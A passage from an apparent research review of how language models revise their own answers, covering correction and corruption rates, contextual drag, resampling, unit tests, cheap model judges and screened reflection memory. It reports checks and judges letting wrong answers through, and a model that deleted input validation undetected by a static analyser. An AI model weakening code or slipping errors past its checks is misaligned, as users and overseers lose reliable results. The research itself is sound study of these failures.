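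Fine-tuning brought κ below one, but for two of the models it did so mainly by stopping them from changing their answers. GPT-3.5 corrected 52 percent of its wrong answers before the training and about 6 percent after it. This drop is expected, because every training example rewarded keeping the first answer. GPT-4o was the exception, since it stopped changing right answers to wrong ones but still corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers. Training on yes-no questions also reduced its corruption rate on programming tasks from 21.9 to 7.0 percent.

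### Written options and free answers

The format of a question affects how easily a model can change its answer. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. One set of questions was about whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other was a small version of TruthfulQA. The models then reviewed their previous answers for up to five rounds.

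Models often changed their free-form answers. Many of the early changes were corrections, but corruptions became more common in later rounds, and accuracy usually levelled off or fell after the first round or two. On multiple-choice questions, models rarely changed their answers in either direction, so both c and d were low. Rahmani and colleagues call this "logit inertia", meaning that the model's scores for the options barely move once it has chosen. This explanation is a hypothesis, because they inferred it from how seldom the written answers changed.

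The opposite pattern appears in Stav and colleagues' results on the hard reasoning tasks of BBEH, where four of the five models had a higher corruption rate on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38 percent of its answers from right to wrong on multiple-choice questions, counting only those that were right at first, and 24 percent on open ones. But the two sets had different questions and prompts, so the format may not be the cause. Rahmani and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same questions in both formats, but a language model marked the open answers, so some apparent changes may be rewordings that received a different mark.

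Plausible wrong options may lead a model to switch answers, as Huang and colleagues suggested for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, whereas a model that doubts a free-form answer has to think of another one. *Who Flips?* tested a stronger influence by giving seven frontier models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had chosen the right one. They switched between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of the time, and more often when the prompt presented the argument as the model's own, as it would be in a self-written critique.

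The two studies may disagree because their review prompts differed: Rahmani and colleagues only asked for a review, while Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to find problems. Tempting options probably lead the model away from correct answers mainly when something else has already given it a reason to change its first answer. Testing this would require varying the prompt and the format together.

### What wording can do

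Liu and colleagues advise leaving all positive and negative phrases out of prompts, including "find the problem" and "correct your answer". "Are you sure?" seems to follow this advice, and Zhang and colleagues call it a fair prompt, but it still lowered accuracy on yes-no questions for all of their models. Zhang and colleagues also tried a blunt accusation and the even-handed review prompt that Huang and colleagues had used. Each cell gives c, d and κ, and c for the second and third wordings was calculated from the accuracies.

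| Model | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong." | "Could be either correct or incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29%, 11%, 1.31 | 20%, 5%, 1.08 | 19%, 6%, 1.14 |
| o1-preview | 41%, 13%, 1.30 | 54%, 24%, 1.70 | 54%, 23%, 1.65 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60%, 29%, 1.42 | 48%, 27%, 1.50 | 48%, 22%, 1.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23%, 8%, 1.08 | 29%, 11%, 1.14 | 42%, 28%, 1.67 |

How fair a prompt sounds is a poor guide to its effect on a model. Of the prompts, the accusation did the least harm to GPT-4o, while the even-handed one did the most harm to DeepSeek-R1. In the 2026 pushback experiment with two small models, Qwen changed its answers most often in response to doubt expressed without a reason, and Llama in response to emotional appeals. Anyone who wants a safe wording has to test it on the model they plan to use.

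Across the table, wordings that made a model spoil fewer right answers generally made it correct fewer wrong ones too. They seem to change how willing the model is to switch more than how well it tells right from wrong. Lowering both rates is worthwhile if

p · (fall in d) > (1 − p) · (fall in c)

Changing GPT-4o's follow-up prompt from "Are you sure?" to "You are wrong." preserved correct answers accounting for 5.0 points of accuracy but lost corrections accounting for 1.4 points. With a less accurate model, the lost corrections can outweigh the preserved answers, as they did for Llama 3 8B with the confident prompt that Yang and colleagues tried.

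Discouraging a model from changing its answers has limited benefit. Laban and colleagues point out that a "stubborn" model, one that never changes its answer, would lose no accuracy. But its κ would be exactly one, the same as without a review. A wording can lower κ below one only if it protects right answers more than wrong ones, as repeating the question began to do for GPT-4o.

A model's reluctance to change its answers also has a drawback that review experiments don't measure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a right answer when the user pushes back without evidence and correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. It finds that suppressing the first behavior can weaken the second, so a model trained to ignore "are you sure?" may also ignore a user who has found the mistake.

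## Revisions that repeat or merely resample the first answer

A model that sticks to its answers when challenged keeps the wrong ones as well as the right ones. Its revision may look new because it includes a critique and a full solution, but still follow the same reasoning to the same answer. A model can also solve the question again as if it had never seen the first attempt or the critique, which doesn't reduce errors on average either.

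### Why copying and resampling both give κ = 1

If every revision copies the first answer, c and d are both zero, and κ is exactly one.

For a fresh draw, let qᵢ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. A second draw from the same distribution has the same chance of being right, whatever the first answer was. The expected number of errors is therefore the same before and after,

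Σ(1 − qᵢ)

and κ is one in expectation. Individual answers still change. The model corrects question i with probability (1 − qᵢ)qᵢ, because the first answer has to be wrong and the second right. It corrupts the question with probability qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), which is the same number.

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on each of 50 questions, a 50 percent chance on 30 and a 10 percent chance on 20. On average it gets 62 right. Sampling a new answer to every question then corrects an average of 13.8 of the 38 wrong answers and corrupts 13.8 of the 62 right ones, so c is 36 percent and d is 22 percent. c is higher even though the model has not examined its first answers, because the wrong ones are mostly on questions where its answers vary or usually fail, and the right ones are mostly on questions where it usually succeeds. Resampling can therefore look as if the model is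 targeting its mistakes.

A mixture of the two behaviors also gives a κ of one. If the model repeats its first answer half the time and samples a new one the other half, corrections and corruptions both halve.

Copying the first answer does worse than drawing a fresh one when only wrong answers go back for revision, for example because a program has failed its tests, since there are no right answers to preserve. If the model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, a fresh draw corrects half of the failures and a copy corrects none. Copying can also do harm in an ordinary review if a wrong draft misleads the model more than a right draft helps it.

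In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured the harm from copying failed programs. Small code models attempted 378 Python tasks and had up to eight more tries at each one they failed. In one condition, the retry prompt contained only the original task. In another, it also included the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6 percent of the tasks at first. Retries with only the task raised this to 74.9 percent (κ = 0.58), while retries that included the failed program raised it to 68.8 percent (κ = 0.72). Adding the actual test results to the failed program left the score at 68.8 percent.

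When the models could see their last program, between 33 and 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14 percent when they could not. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the difference in final scores between the two conditions was small enough to be chance. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better one to copy. The loss from seeing the program shrinks with model size partly because better models fail fewer tasks at first. But even as a share of those failed tasks, the loss fell from about 14 percent for the smallest of the three models to 6 percent for the largest.

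### Contextual drag

A reasoning model might avoid this problem by checking a draft before using it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Drag*, a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They gave 11 models problems, each with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution step by step, give a verdict on it, and then write a correct solution. They compared the results with the same models' answers when given only the problems. The eight problem sets covered competition mathematics, science and general knowledge, code, and the Game of 24.

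Cheng and colleagues took the wrong solutions from the three open-weight models that did best on each set, so a model was not always reading its own work. They kept only problems that those models had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They tested GPT-5 only on mathematics. The table shows accuracy in percent on two of the sets.

| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
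|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |

Cheng and colleagues summarize the effect as a drop of 10 to 20 percent, but it varied widely. GPT-5 lost less than one percentage point with one draft on AIME 2024, while GPT-OSS-20B lost 36 points on general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also lost little, but their published scores need checking because they are identical in six of twelve conditions. The AIME 2025 figures come from only 13 problems, with 16 responses to each.

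Since every draft was wrong, accuracy with a draft measures how often models corrected it, and accuracy without one measures how often a fresh attempt would solve the same problems. The comparison does not measure how often revision turns right answers into wrong ones. Right drafts generally helped, so an ordinary review, which mixes right and wrong drafts, would lose less accuracy than the table suggests. Revision can still lower accuracy, as it did when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own latest answer, right or wrong, and gradually became less accurate. A majority vote among independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

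Solutions to the Game of 24 can be compared to measure how much of a draft's reasoning a later solution keeps. A solution such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) forms a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another, so replacing a plus sign with a minus sign counts as one edit. When models had read a wrong draft, their solutions were closer to it than the solutions they wrote without it. They reused the structure of the failed calculation even when they did not repeat it exactly.

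Better error detection only partly solved the problem. When the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it, accuracy still fell substantially on most of the sets. Cheng and colleagues also separately examined responses in which a model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these responses, the two Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy, sometimes exceeding their scores without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. In the detection and repair scheme, a model can therefore have a high detection rate h but a low c, because the rejected draft lowers the repair rate r.

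Of the three remedies they tried, one had the model rewrite the draft before using it. Another, filtering, had the model plan its own strategy and then keep only the draft's correct and useful steps. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, rewriting raised GPT-OSS-20B from 20.5 to 62.2 percent, slightly above its 58.6 percent without a draft. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rewriting reached 33.3 percent and filtering 43.7 percent, both below the 47.0 percent without a draft. Both methods at least doubled the computation needed to answer.

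As a third remedy, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 examples of rejecting a wrong draft and solving the problem from the beginning, and 40,000 of accepting a right one. With a wrong draft in the prompt, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5 to 40.6 percent, still below the 51.9 percent without a draft. On AIME 2025 it rose by only two points. Training also made the model less accurate when the draft was right.

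### Less exploration after a first answer

A review adds the wrong draft to the prompt and also makes the prompt longer, which might distract a model. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. They compared independent answers with chains of revisions on AIME 2025 and on 167 programming problems. For the same number of solutions, independent answers did better when a vote chose among them in mathematics and a set of tests did so in programming.

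Prompt length explained little of the gap. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the programming problems almost unchanged, at 63.2 percent with the code and 62.2 percent without it. The choice of final answer did not explain the gap either. The chains remained behind even when an ideal selector picked a right answer whenever one was available, which means they contained a right answer less often.

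The models also reasoned less when the prompt included earlier solutions. With up to eight such solutions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens of thinking per programming problem. In one chain, Qwen3-14B answered 147 to a counting problem whose correct answer is 735. Its next revision repeated the steps almost word for word, including a false claim from number theory, and gave 147 again. On the mathematics problems, "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems in its solution. This is consistent with the idea that the critique mostly kept the model close to its earlier solution.

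### A direct comparison with fresh answers

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested whether revising an answer differs from answering again. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, either saw their first answer with its explanation and had to agree or disagree, or answered the question again without seeing the first answer.

On MalAlgoQA, where the model picks which of four explanations leads to a given answer in mathematics, scores for revising and answering afresh differed by half a percentage point or less for four of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.9 percent when it revised and 82.9 percent when it answered afresh. On TISER, a set of questions about the order of events, revision raised the same model's accuracy from 53.0 to 54.8 percent. The paper's table marks this gain as statistically significant, although the text reports no significant gains.

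Equal accuracy alone does not prove that the models were resampling, because copying would produce the same result. The Amazon researchers therefore also counted how often answers changed. On MalAlgoQA, the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. The researchers take this as evidence of error detection, but it is not, because fresh draws would produce a similar pattern. When κ is one, the ratio of c to d is p/(1 − p), and the ratio of the two revision rates is at least that high, because a wrong answer can also change to another wrong one. At the models' starting accuracies, this minimum runs from 3 for Mistral Large to about 18 for DeepSeek-R1.

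With an oracle's help, the models kept at least 97 percent of their right answers, which accounted for much of their gain in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at correcting wrong answers, but it fixed only 41.3 percent of them.

The study's most unusual feature is a human comparison, in which crowdworkers without special expertise answered the same questions and then revised answers under the same instructions. Their average accuracy on MalAlgoQA rose from 83.0 to 88.0 percent (κ = 0.71), while GPT-4o's fell from 80.1 to 78.7 percent (κ = 1.07). Later models also declined slightly, GPT-5-mini from 96.8 to 96.4 percent and GPT-5.2 from 84.2 to 83.1 percent.

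People's improvement on revision may mean that reviewing an answer helps more than answering again, but the experiment doesn't establish this because its statistical tests compare revision with a fresh answer only for the models. People may do better the second time because they have had practice or more time to think, even if they never find a mistake in their first answer.

The results were worse on a more subjective task, predicting the score from 1 to 10 that a reviewer had given a film. All five models had a higher mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores) when they revised than when they answered afresh. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 1.59 to 2.05. The researchers call the pattern distributional flattening, because revised ratings seemed to drift toward the model's usual range. For example, if a model correctly predicts scores of 2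 and 9 and then changes them to 4 and 7, its mean squared error rises from 0 to 4.

The instruction to agree or disagree caused part of this harm. When the researchers instead told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and the harm shrank but did not disappear. The researchers acknowledge that flattening is only one possible explanation for the higher error.

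One explanation for why revisions repeat or merely resample the first answer comes from information theory. The model produced its first answer from the question alone, so reading that answer cannot give it new information about the truth. This would rule out improvement for a reasoner that already draws every conclusion the question supports. A language model does not, so more computation can improve its answer without new information. For example, taking a majority vote among fresh draws reduces errors. The argument therefore does not prove that self-review must fail, but it does explain why any gain has to come from better use of the question.

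### Near-perfect feedback and confident errors

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave solvers more than an oracle label. A second model with access to near-complete correct answers explained what was wrong with each attempt, and the solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. The solvers included Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, and two Llama 4 models. Only unsolved problems continued to the next round, so d was zero and errors could not increase. Accuracy rose but leveled off below what the models could have achieved if they had fully used the feedback.

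The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that the two versions of Claude still had not solved. It attributed 62.8 to 100 percent of these failures, depending on the task, to the solver's resistance to good feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. The 100 percent figures are for AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and for one version of Claude on GPQA. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96 percent of a sample. "Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these cases, since a solver can accept a hint to a competition problem and still lack the skill to use it.

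Raising the temperature from round to round barely helped the Llama models. Their answers became more varied, but the new ones were often wrong too. Scores improved more when the model generated 25 answers and software discarded those that had already failed, then picked one of the rest at random, but all of the scores still fell short of the target. On a question with four options, ruling out three wrong ones leaves only the right one, so a model that fails such a question for ten rounds must have produced 25 answers that all repeated options it had already tried.

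Confidence helps explain this. *Feedback Friction* measured it with semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers to a question mostly mean the same thing. Answers with low entropy resisted correction the most. A simpler measure, the average probability of the tokens in the first response, did not predict final accuracy on five-digit multiplication.

Errors that a model makes on nearly every attempt are hard to fix by either revising the answer or sampling a new one. If a model has a 2 percent chance of answering a question correctly, ten independent attempts have only an 18 percent chance of including a right answer. When a revision repeats a wrong answer, the model may appear to have copied it from the context, even though it would have given the same answer anyway.

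### Hiding the first attempt

Removing the first attempt from the prompt is the obvious way to stop a model from copying it. *MoE-Context* (2026) reports a 30-question test of a system that can hide parts of a conversation. When the model could see an earlier wrong attempt, it repeated the wrong value 26 times and answered correctly 3 times. With the attempt hidden, it repeated the wrong value 5 times and answered correctly 16 times. In all five repeats, the model's own summary of the failed attempt contained the wrong value. When the summaries were also hidden, the model never repeated the wrong value and answered correctly 15 times.

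If a model always takes the most probable token, hiding its failed attempt leads it to produce the same answer again, because the prompt is the same. Gumaan (2026) found this in *Feedback That Backfires*, a study of very small models that issue commands to software tools. Deleting a failed command from the record made the models repeat it more often than leaving it there did. Leaving it there also encouraged repetition, raising the command's probability among four candidates from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it, mostly because its text was now in the prompt. Replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the measured increase.

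Even with sampling, answering every question again from scratch has an expected κ of one. This reduces errors only if there is a way to identify which answers need replacing, such as a failed test, or to combine several answers, such as a vote. Otherwise, hiding the first attempt corrects more wrong answers but also puts more right ones at risk of being replaced by wrong ones.

Starting over also discards any sound work in a wrong attempt. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, Nemotron-32B solved 92.0 percent of the HMMT 2025 problems when it extracted the useful steps from wrong drafts, compared with 80.4 percent when it started from scratch. The strategy it wrote first may account for some of that gain, but the wrong drafts probably contributed too. In *AhaPro*, a picture-puzzle test by Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), removing the earlier reasoning after a model had noticed a conflict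 made it much less likely to keep its wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to find the right one.

One compromise is to hide the failed attempt and keep some advice. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested this on programs for a simulated robot arm. A 7-billion-parameter model had five more tries at each of 252 failures. It recovered from 68.3 percent of them when it wrote new programs without advice, and from 85.3 percent when it also received short instructions matched to the type of failure, such as lifting an object after grasping it. It recovered from only 21.4 percent when it received the same kind of instructions but was shown the failed program and had to edit it.

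Instructions chosen for a different type of failure worked just as well, at 86.1 percent, so the benefit seems to have come from general guidance about the task rather than advice about the specific failure. In a separate test, giving such guidance from the start, along with a slightly different instruction for writing the program, raised success on the first attempt from 19.3 to 36.9 percent. Part of the apparent learning from failure was again the effect of a better prompt that could have been given at the start. Unsuitable advice also did harm. On a task that required the robot to grasp a nut by its rim, instructions to grasp objects at the center lowered recovery from 97.5 to 82.5 percent.

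Theory has so far added little to these experiments. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that succeeds with probability p₀ on a clean first attempt and with a lower probability p₁ on each retry that has a failure in its context. The chance of success within K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Yang fits this to one company's coding agent, which solved 76.1 percent of its tasks in one attempt and 81.2 percent in three. The fit gives a p₁ of 11.3 percent, which Yang attributes to failed attempts in the context. But the tasks left after a first failure are also harder than average, which alone lowers the success rate of retries. Two other agents in the paper started each attempt fresh, without seeing earlier failures, and still scored 35 and 37 points lower than expected if all tasks were equally difficult. A drop in success rate after the first attempt is therefore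 weak evidence of copying unless the same tasks also get fresh attempts for comparison.

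## Outside checks and the power to reject a revision

A model can reduce its errors by retrying only the questions it got wrong. Retrying every question does not reduce errors on average. An outside check, such as a unit test, a calculator or a proof checker, can identify the wrong answers. It can also compare a revision with the previous answer and reject the revision if it is no better.

A check is sound if it accepts only right answers, and complete if it accepts all of them. A check that is both works like an oracle label, so d is zero and κ is 1 − c. Unlike an oracle label, a test doesn't require the programmer to know the answer.

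Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 400 of them wrong, and each round of revision repairs half of the wrong programs it receives. With a perfect check, the number of wrong programs falls to 200, 100 and 50 over three rounds. Now suppose the check accepts one in ten wrong programs, and nobody rechecks the programs it accepts. At the start, it accepts 40 of the 400 wrong programs and sends back the other 360, and the model repairs 180 of those.

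| Check | Wrong at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Misses one in ten | 400 | 220 | 139 | 103 | 73 |

With the imperfect check, κ climbs from 0.55 to 0.63 and 0.74, and eventually reaches one. In terms of the detection rate h and the repair rate r, the share of the original errors that remains for good is

(1 − h)/(1 − h + h·r)

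This is 18 percent in the example. Better repair lowers it, but even if every repair succeeded, the 10 percent that the check missed at first would remain.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers does less damage if the model can keep trying, because a sound check will also reject any revision that makes the answer wrong. With a single attempt, a correct answer that is rejected is lost. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed a coding agent whose patches for real software faults had to satisfy a language model acting as judge. With one attempt per fault, the judge lowered the share of faults resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

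### Unit tests as the check

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models write programs for the 164 HumanEval problems. When a program failed its tests, the model received the program and the error message and tried again, up to four times. The table shows how many programs were still failing for four of the models.

| Model | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | κ, round 1 | κ, round 4 |
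|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 44 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

κ can't exceed one here, since a program that has passed never goes back. But c shrinks quickly. If Llama 3.1 8B had kept repairing 18.5 percent of its failures, as it did in the first round, about 24 would have been left instead of 38. The models repaired about 77 percent of errors caused by undefined names, but only 45 percent of those in which the program ran and gave the wrong result. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) also reports that logical errors were hard to repair, and that reasoning models kept improving over the rounds while other models levelled off early.

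*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) presents a theorem about a model working with a formal verifier, a program that proves properties of code. It treats the work as four stages followed by a "verified" state that the process never leaves. If every attempt has at least a fixed chance δ, greater than zero, of completing the current stage, the process is certain to reach the verified state eventually and takes at most 4/δ attempts on average. All seven of Arimbur's models failed certain HumanEval problems in all five attempts, and for such problems δ may be too small for the guarantee to be useful.

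A failed test shows that a program is wrong and gives details about what went wrong. Verma's experiment on small code models separates the effects of the two. Giving the three main models the real test output, rather than only a notice that the program was incorrect, raised their final scores by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points, and Verma found none of these differences significant. Nearly all the benefit seems to have come from knowing that the program was wrong.

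Stronger models may benefit more from the message. In Arimbur's tests, Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.3 percent with repair and 90.9 percent with five independent attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.8 percent with repair and 79.9 percent with independent attempts. These differences amount to only four or five programs, and the independent attempts used a higher temperature.

### What incomplete checks let through

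Arimbur used the same tests to stop the loop and to mark the result, so a faulty program that passed them counted as right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, avoided this by letting models retry until a program passed the original tests of HumanEval or MBPP, then marking it with a much larger set. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

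The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a faulty program does. When Stroebl and colleagues applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

Iyengar measured a different rate, the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the tests. On HumanEval this share rose with ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model can write far fewer wrong programs, even if a larger share of them pass. If a weak model writes 100 right programs out of 1,000 and 1.5 percent of its wrong ones pass, about 14 of the 114 accepted programs are wrong, or 12 percent. If a strong model writes 900 right programs out of 1,000 and 31 percent of its wrong ones pass, 31 of the 931 accepted programs are wrong, or 3 percent.

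Language models can share blind spots, which is a problem when one is used to check another. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of these answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15 percent of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more judges. The actual share was a third.

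Adding judges therefore helps only sometimes. Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers the best achievable accuracy when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. On the MATH problems, going from one verdict to nine multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of right answers by 1.026, and the share of questions answered correctly barely changed. On GPQA's science questions, the vote cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points.

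An incomplete check can also make revisions seem safer than they are. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, had GPT-5-Nano revise programs ten times and rejected any revision in which a static analyser, a tool that scans code for known faulty patterns, found a new fault. No program ended with more serious faults of the kind the analyser could detect. But another model, reviewing the final code, found more hidden weaknesses than at the start in 20 of 96 cases (20.8 percent), compared with 12 of 96 (12.5 percent) without the analyser. This difference could be chance, so the results are better evidence that the analyser failed to prevent hidden damage than that it caused any. In one case, a user had asked for simpler code and the model deleted the function that validated input, which matched none of the analyser's patterns.

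Checks can also reject correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tested agents on reviving old software, reports an audit of its own checks that found 28 defects. Of these, 24 caused checks to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

### Cheap verifiers

Companies often save money by having a small model answer first and another model judge the answer. If the judge rejects it, a more expensive model answers instead. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how many wrong answers such a judge accepts. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the answer key, which the researchers used only for measurement.

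When the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini judged answers to GSM8K, it accepted 12 percent of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55 percent of those from a model with 14 billion, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. On harder MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 percent of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while two stronger judges accepted between 5 and 9 percent.

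If a rejected answer had a 50 percent chance of repair, then by the formula 59 percent of the errors would remain with the cheap judge and about 10 percent with a judge that misses one error in twenty. GPT-4.1, the better judge, rejected 46 percent of the answers although only 39 percent were wrong. Given its miss rate, it rejected roughly one right answer in seven.

Rajput and colleagues also retrained the small model on corrections of its rejected answers. Based on the judge's verdicts, the error rate of the delivered answers stayed at about 3 percent, but the true rate varied between 14 and 32 percent. Anyone running such a system needs to occasionally check a sample of answers independently of the judge.

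Their theory predicts that this kind of retraining cannot directly remove errors the judge accepts, so the error rate should level off near the initial share of answers that were both wrong and accepted. They could show this only in a simulation, where the rate settled at 25 percent, somewhat below the predicted 33 percent. The real models got worse with retraining, so those experiments did not test the prediction.

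### Reflections stored with and without screening

When a system stores a model's notes for later attempts, as *Reflexion* does, one false note can make many later answers wrong. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which one model divides a task among several others and stored notes guide them all. It measures how far the notes leave performance below the best possible, on a scale from zero to one. We call this shortfall V.

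For notes that enter the memory without screening, the theorems assume limits on how much one round can help or harm:

(1 − γ_max)·V + ν_min ≤ expected V after the round ≤ (1 − γ_min)·V + ν_max

Here γ is the share of the shortfall that a round removes, and ν is the amount that bad notes add. In the long run, the expected shortfall must lie between

ν_min/γ_max and ν_max/γ_min

If each round removes between 20 and 40 percent of the shortfall and adds between 0.02 and 0.06, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.30. When the upper and lower limits are equal for both the fraction removed, γ, and the amount added, ν, the band shrinks to the single value ν/γ. The fixed error rate, d/(c + d), is a special case because the recurrence for wrong answers has γ = c + d and ν = d.

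The lower edge of the band requires a separate assumption that bad notes keep adding error regardless of the memory's state. Chen and colleagues state that a lack of screening does not by itself prove that errors must persist.

With screening, the system runs a fixed test on the memory with and without the new note, and stores the note only if the test score, called the verifier risk, strictly falls. The simplest form of the convergence theorem makes two assumptions. Whenever the risk is above zero, a new note has at least a chance a of passing. A note that passes removes, on average, at least a share b of the remaining risk. After T rounds,

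expected risk ≤ (1 − ab)ᵀ · initial risk

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the risk falls by at least a fifth per round, so after ten rounds it is at most 11 percent of its initial value. If the first assumption is weakened so that the chance of passing can shrink along with the risk, the risk still tends to zero, but more slowly. For a single answer that either passes or fails, b is one and a is the correction rate c, so each round again multiplies the risk by 1 − c.

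The first assumption is demanding, because the model must always have some chance of finding an improvement. The theorem is also about the test score, so low verifier risk means a nearly correct result only if the verifier is calibrated. Calibrated here means that the true shortfall is never more than some fixed multiple of the risk. An exact calculation of the best move in a simple game can meet this condition, but an incomplete set of unit tests does not, since a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues say that in such cases the theorem covers only the verifier risk.

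They also prove a limit on screening by a model that only reads the notes. For example, a note might say to send more work to the first of two machines whose capacities are hidden. Whether this advice is right depends on those capacities, but the note reads the same either way, so the model must treat both cases alike and cannot improve the result in both. The limit applies when the truth depends on something outside the text, so it does not rule out checking a mathematical solution, where the problem contains everything the checker needs.

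In one experiment, a model judging notes by their text accepted 34.5 percent of the harmful notes and 72.8 percent of the helpful ones. A check tied to the environment accepted 6.2 percent of the harmful notes and 85.4 percent of the helpful ones. The final risk was 0.14 with this check, 0.28 with the text-only judge and 0.42 with no screening. It was 0.65 without any notes, so even unscreened notes helped here.

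The order was different on 500 real software faults. Kimi K2.5 resolved 58.4 percent of them with unscreened notes and 72.2 percent with screened notes, while a single agent without shared notes had resolved 70.8 percent in a published run. Screening clearly prevented harm, but it resolved just seven more faults than the single agent, and that comparison was uncontrolled. The same test harness also served as both the check and the final marker, so the result is hard to distinguish from that of an oracle-label experiment.

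### Detailed feedback and low repair rates

A perfect check keeps d at zero, but c still depends on the model. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 tasks that required tools such as search functions, with an average of seven kinds of constraint per task. A task might limit the number of tool calls, fix their order or set the length of the final reply. Software checked every step and gave the model detailed feedback on any constraint it had broken.

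Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 65.36 percent of its violations. All the other models repaired fewer than 60 percent, and OpenAI's o3 repaired 18.57 percent. If we count each violation as an error and ignore new ones, κ would be about 0.35 for Claude and 0.81 for o3. Models may have had no chance to repair some violations, because a task ended automatically once the model used up its allowed rounds. Still, repair rates differed widely between models that received the same kind of feedback, which is consistent with the resistance to near-perfect feedback seen in *Feedback Friction*.

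Repair made a large difference to completion rates. With extended reasoning, Claude completed 14.8 percent of tasks without breaking any constraint, and 34.2 percent when tasks with repaired violations also counted. GPT-5.2 broke fewer constraints but was worse at recovering, so its rate rose only from 18.2 to 24.5 percent. Ye and colleagues also saw Claude and Kimi K2.5 change correct tool settings while repairing wrong ones. A check on the whole step would catch the new error, but the model would then have to fix that error too.

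### Rollback in CyberCorrect

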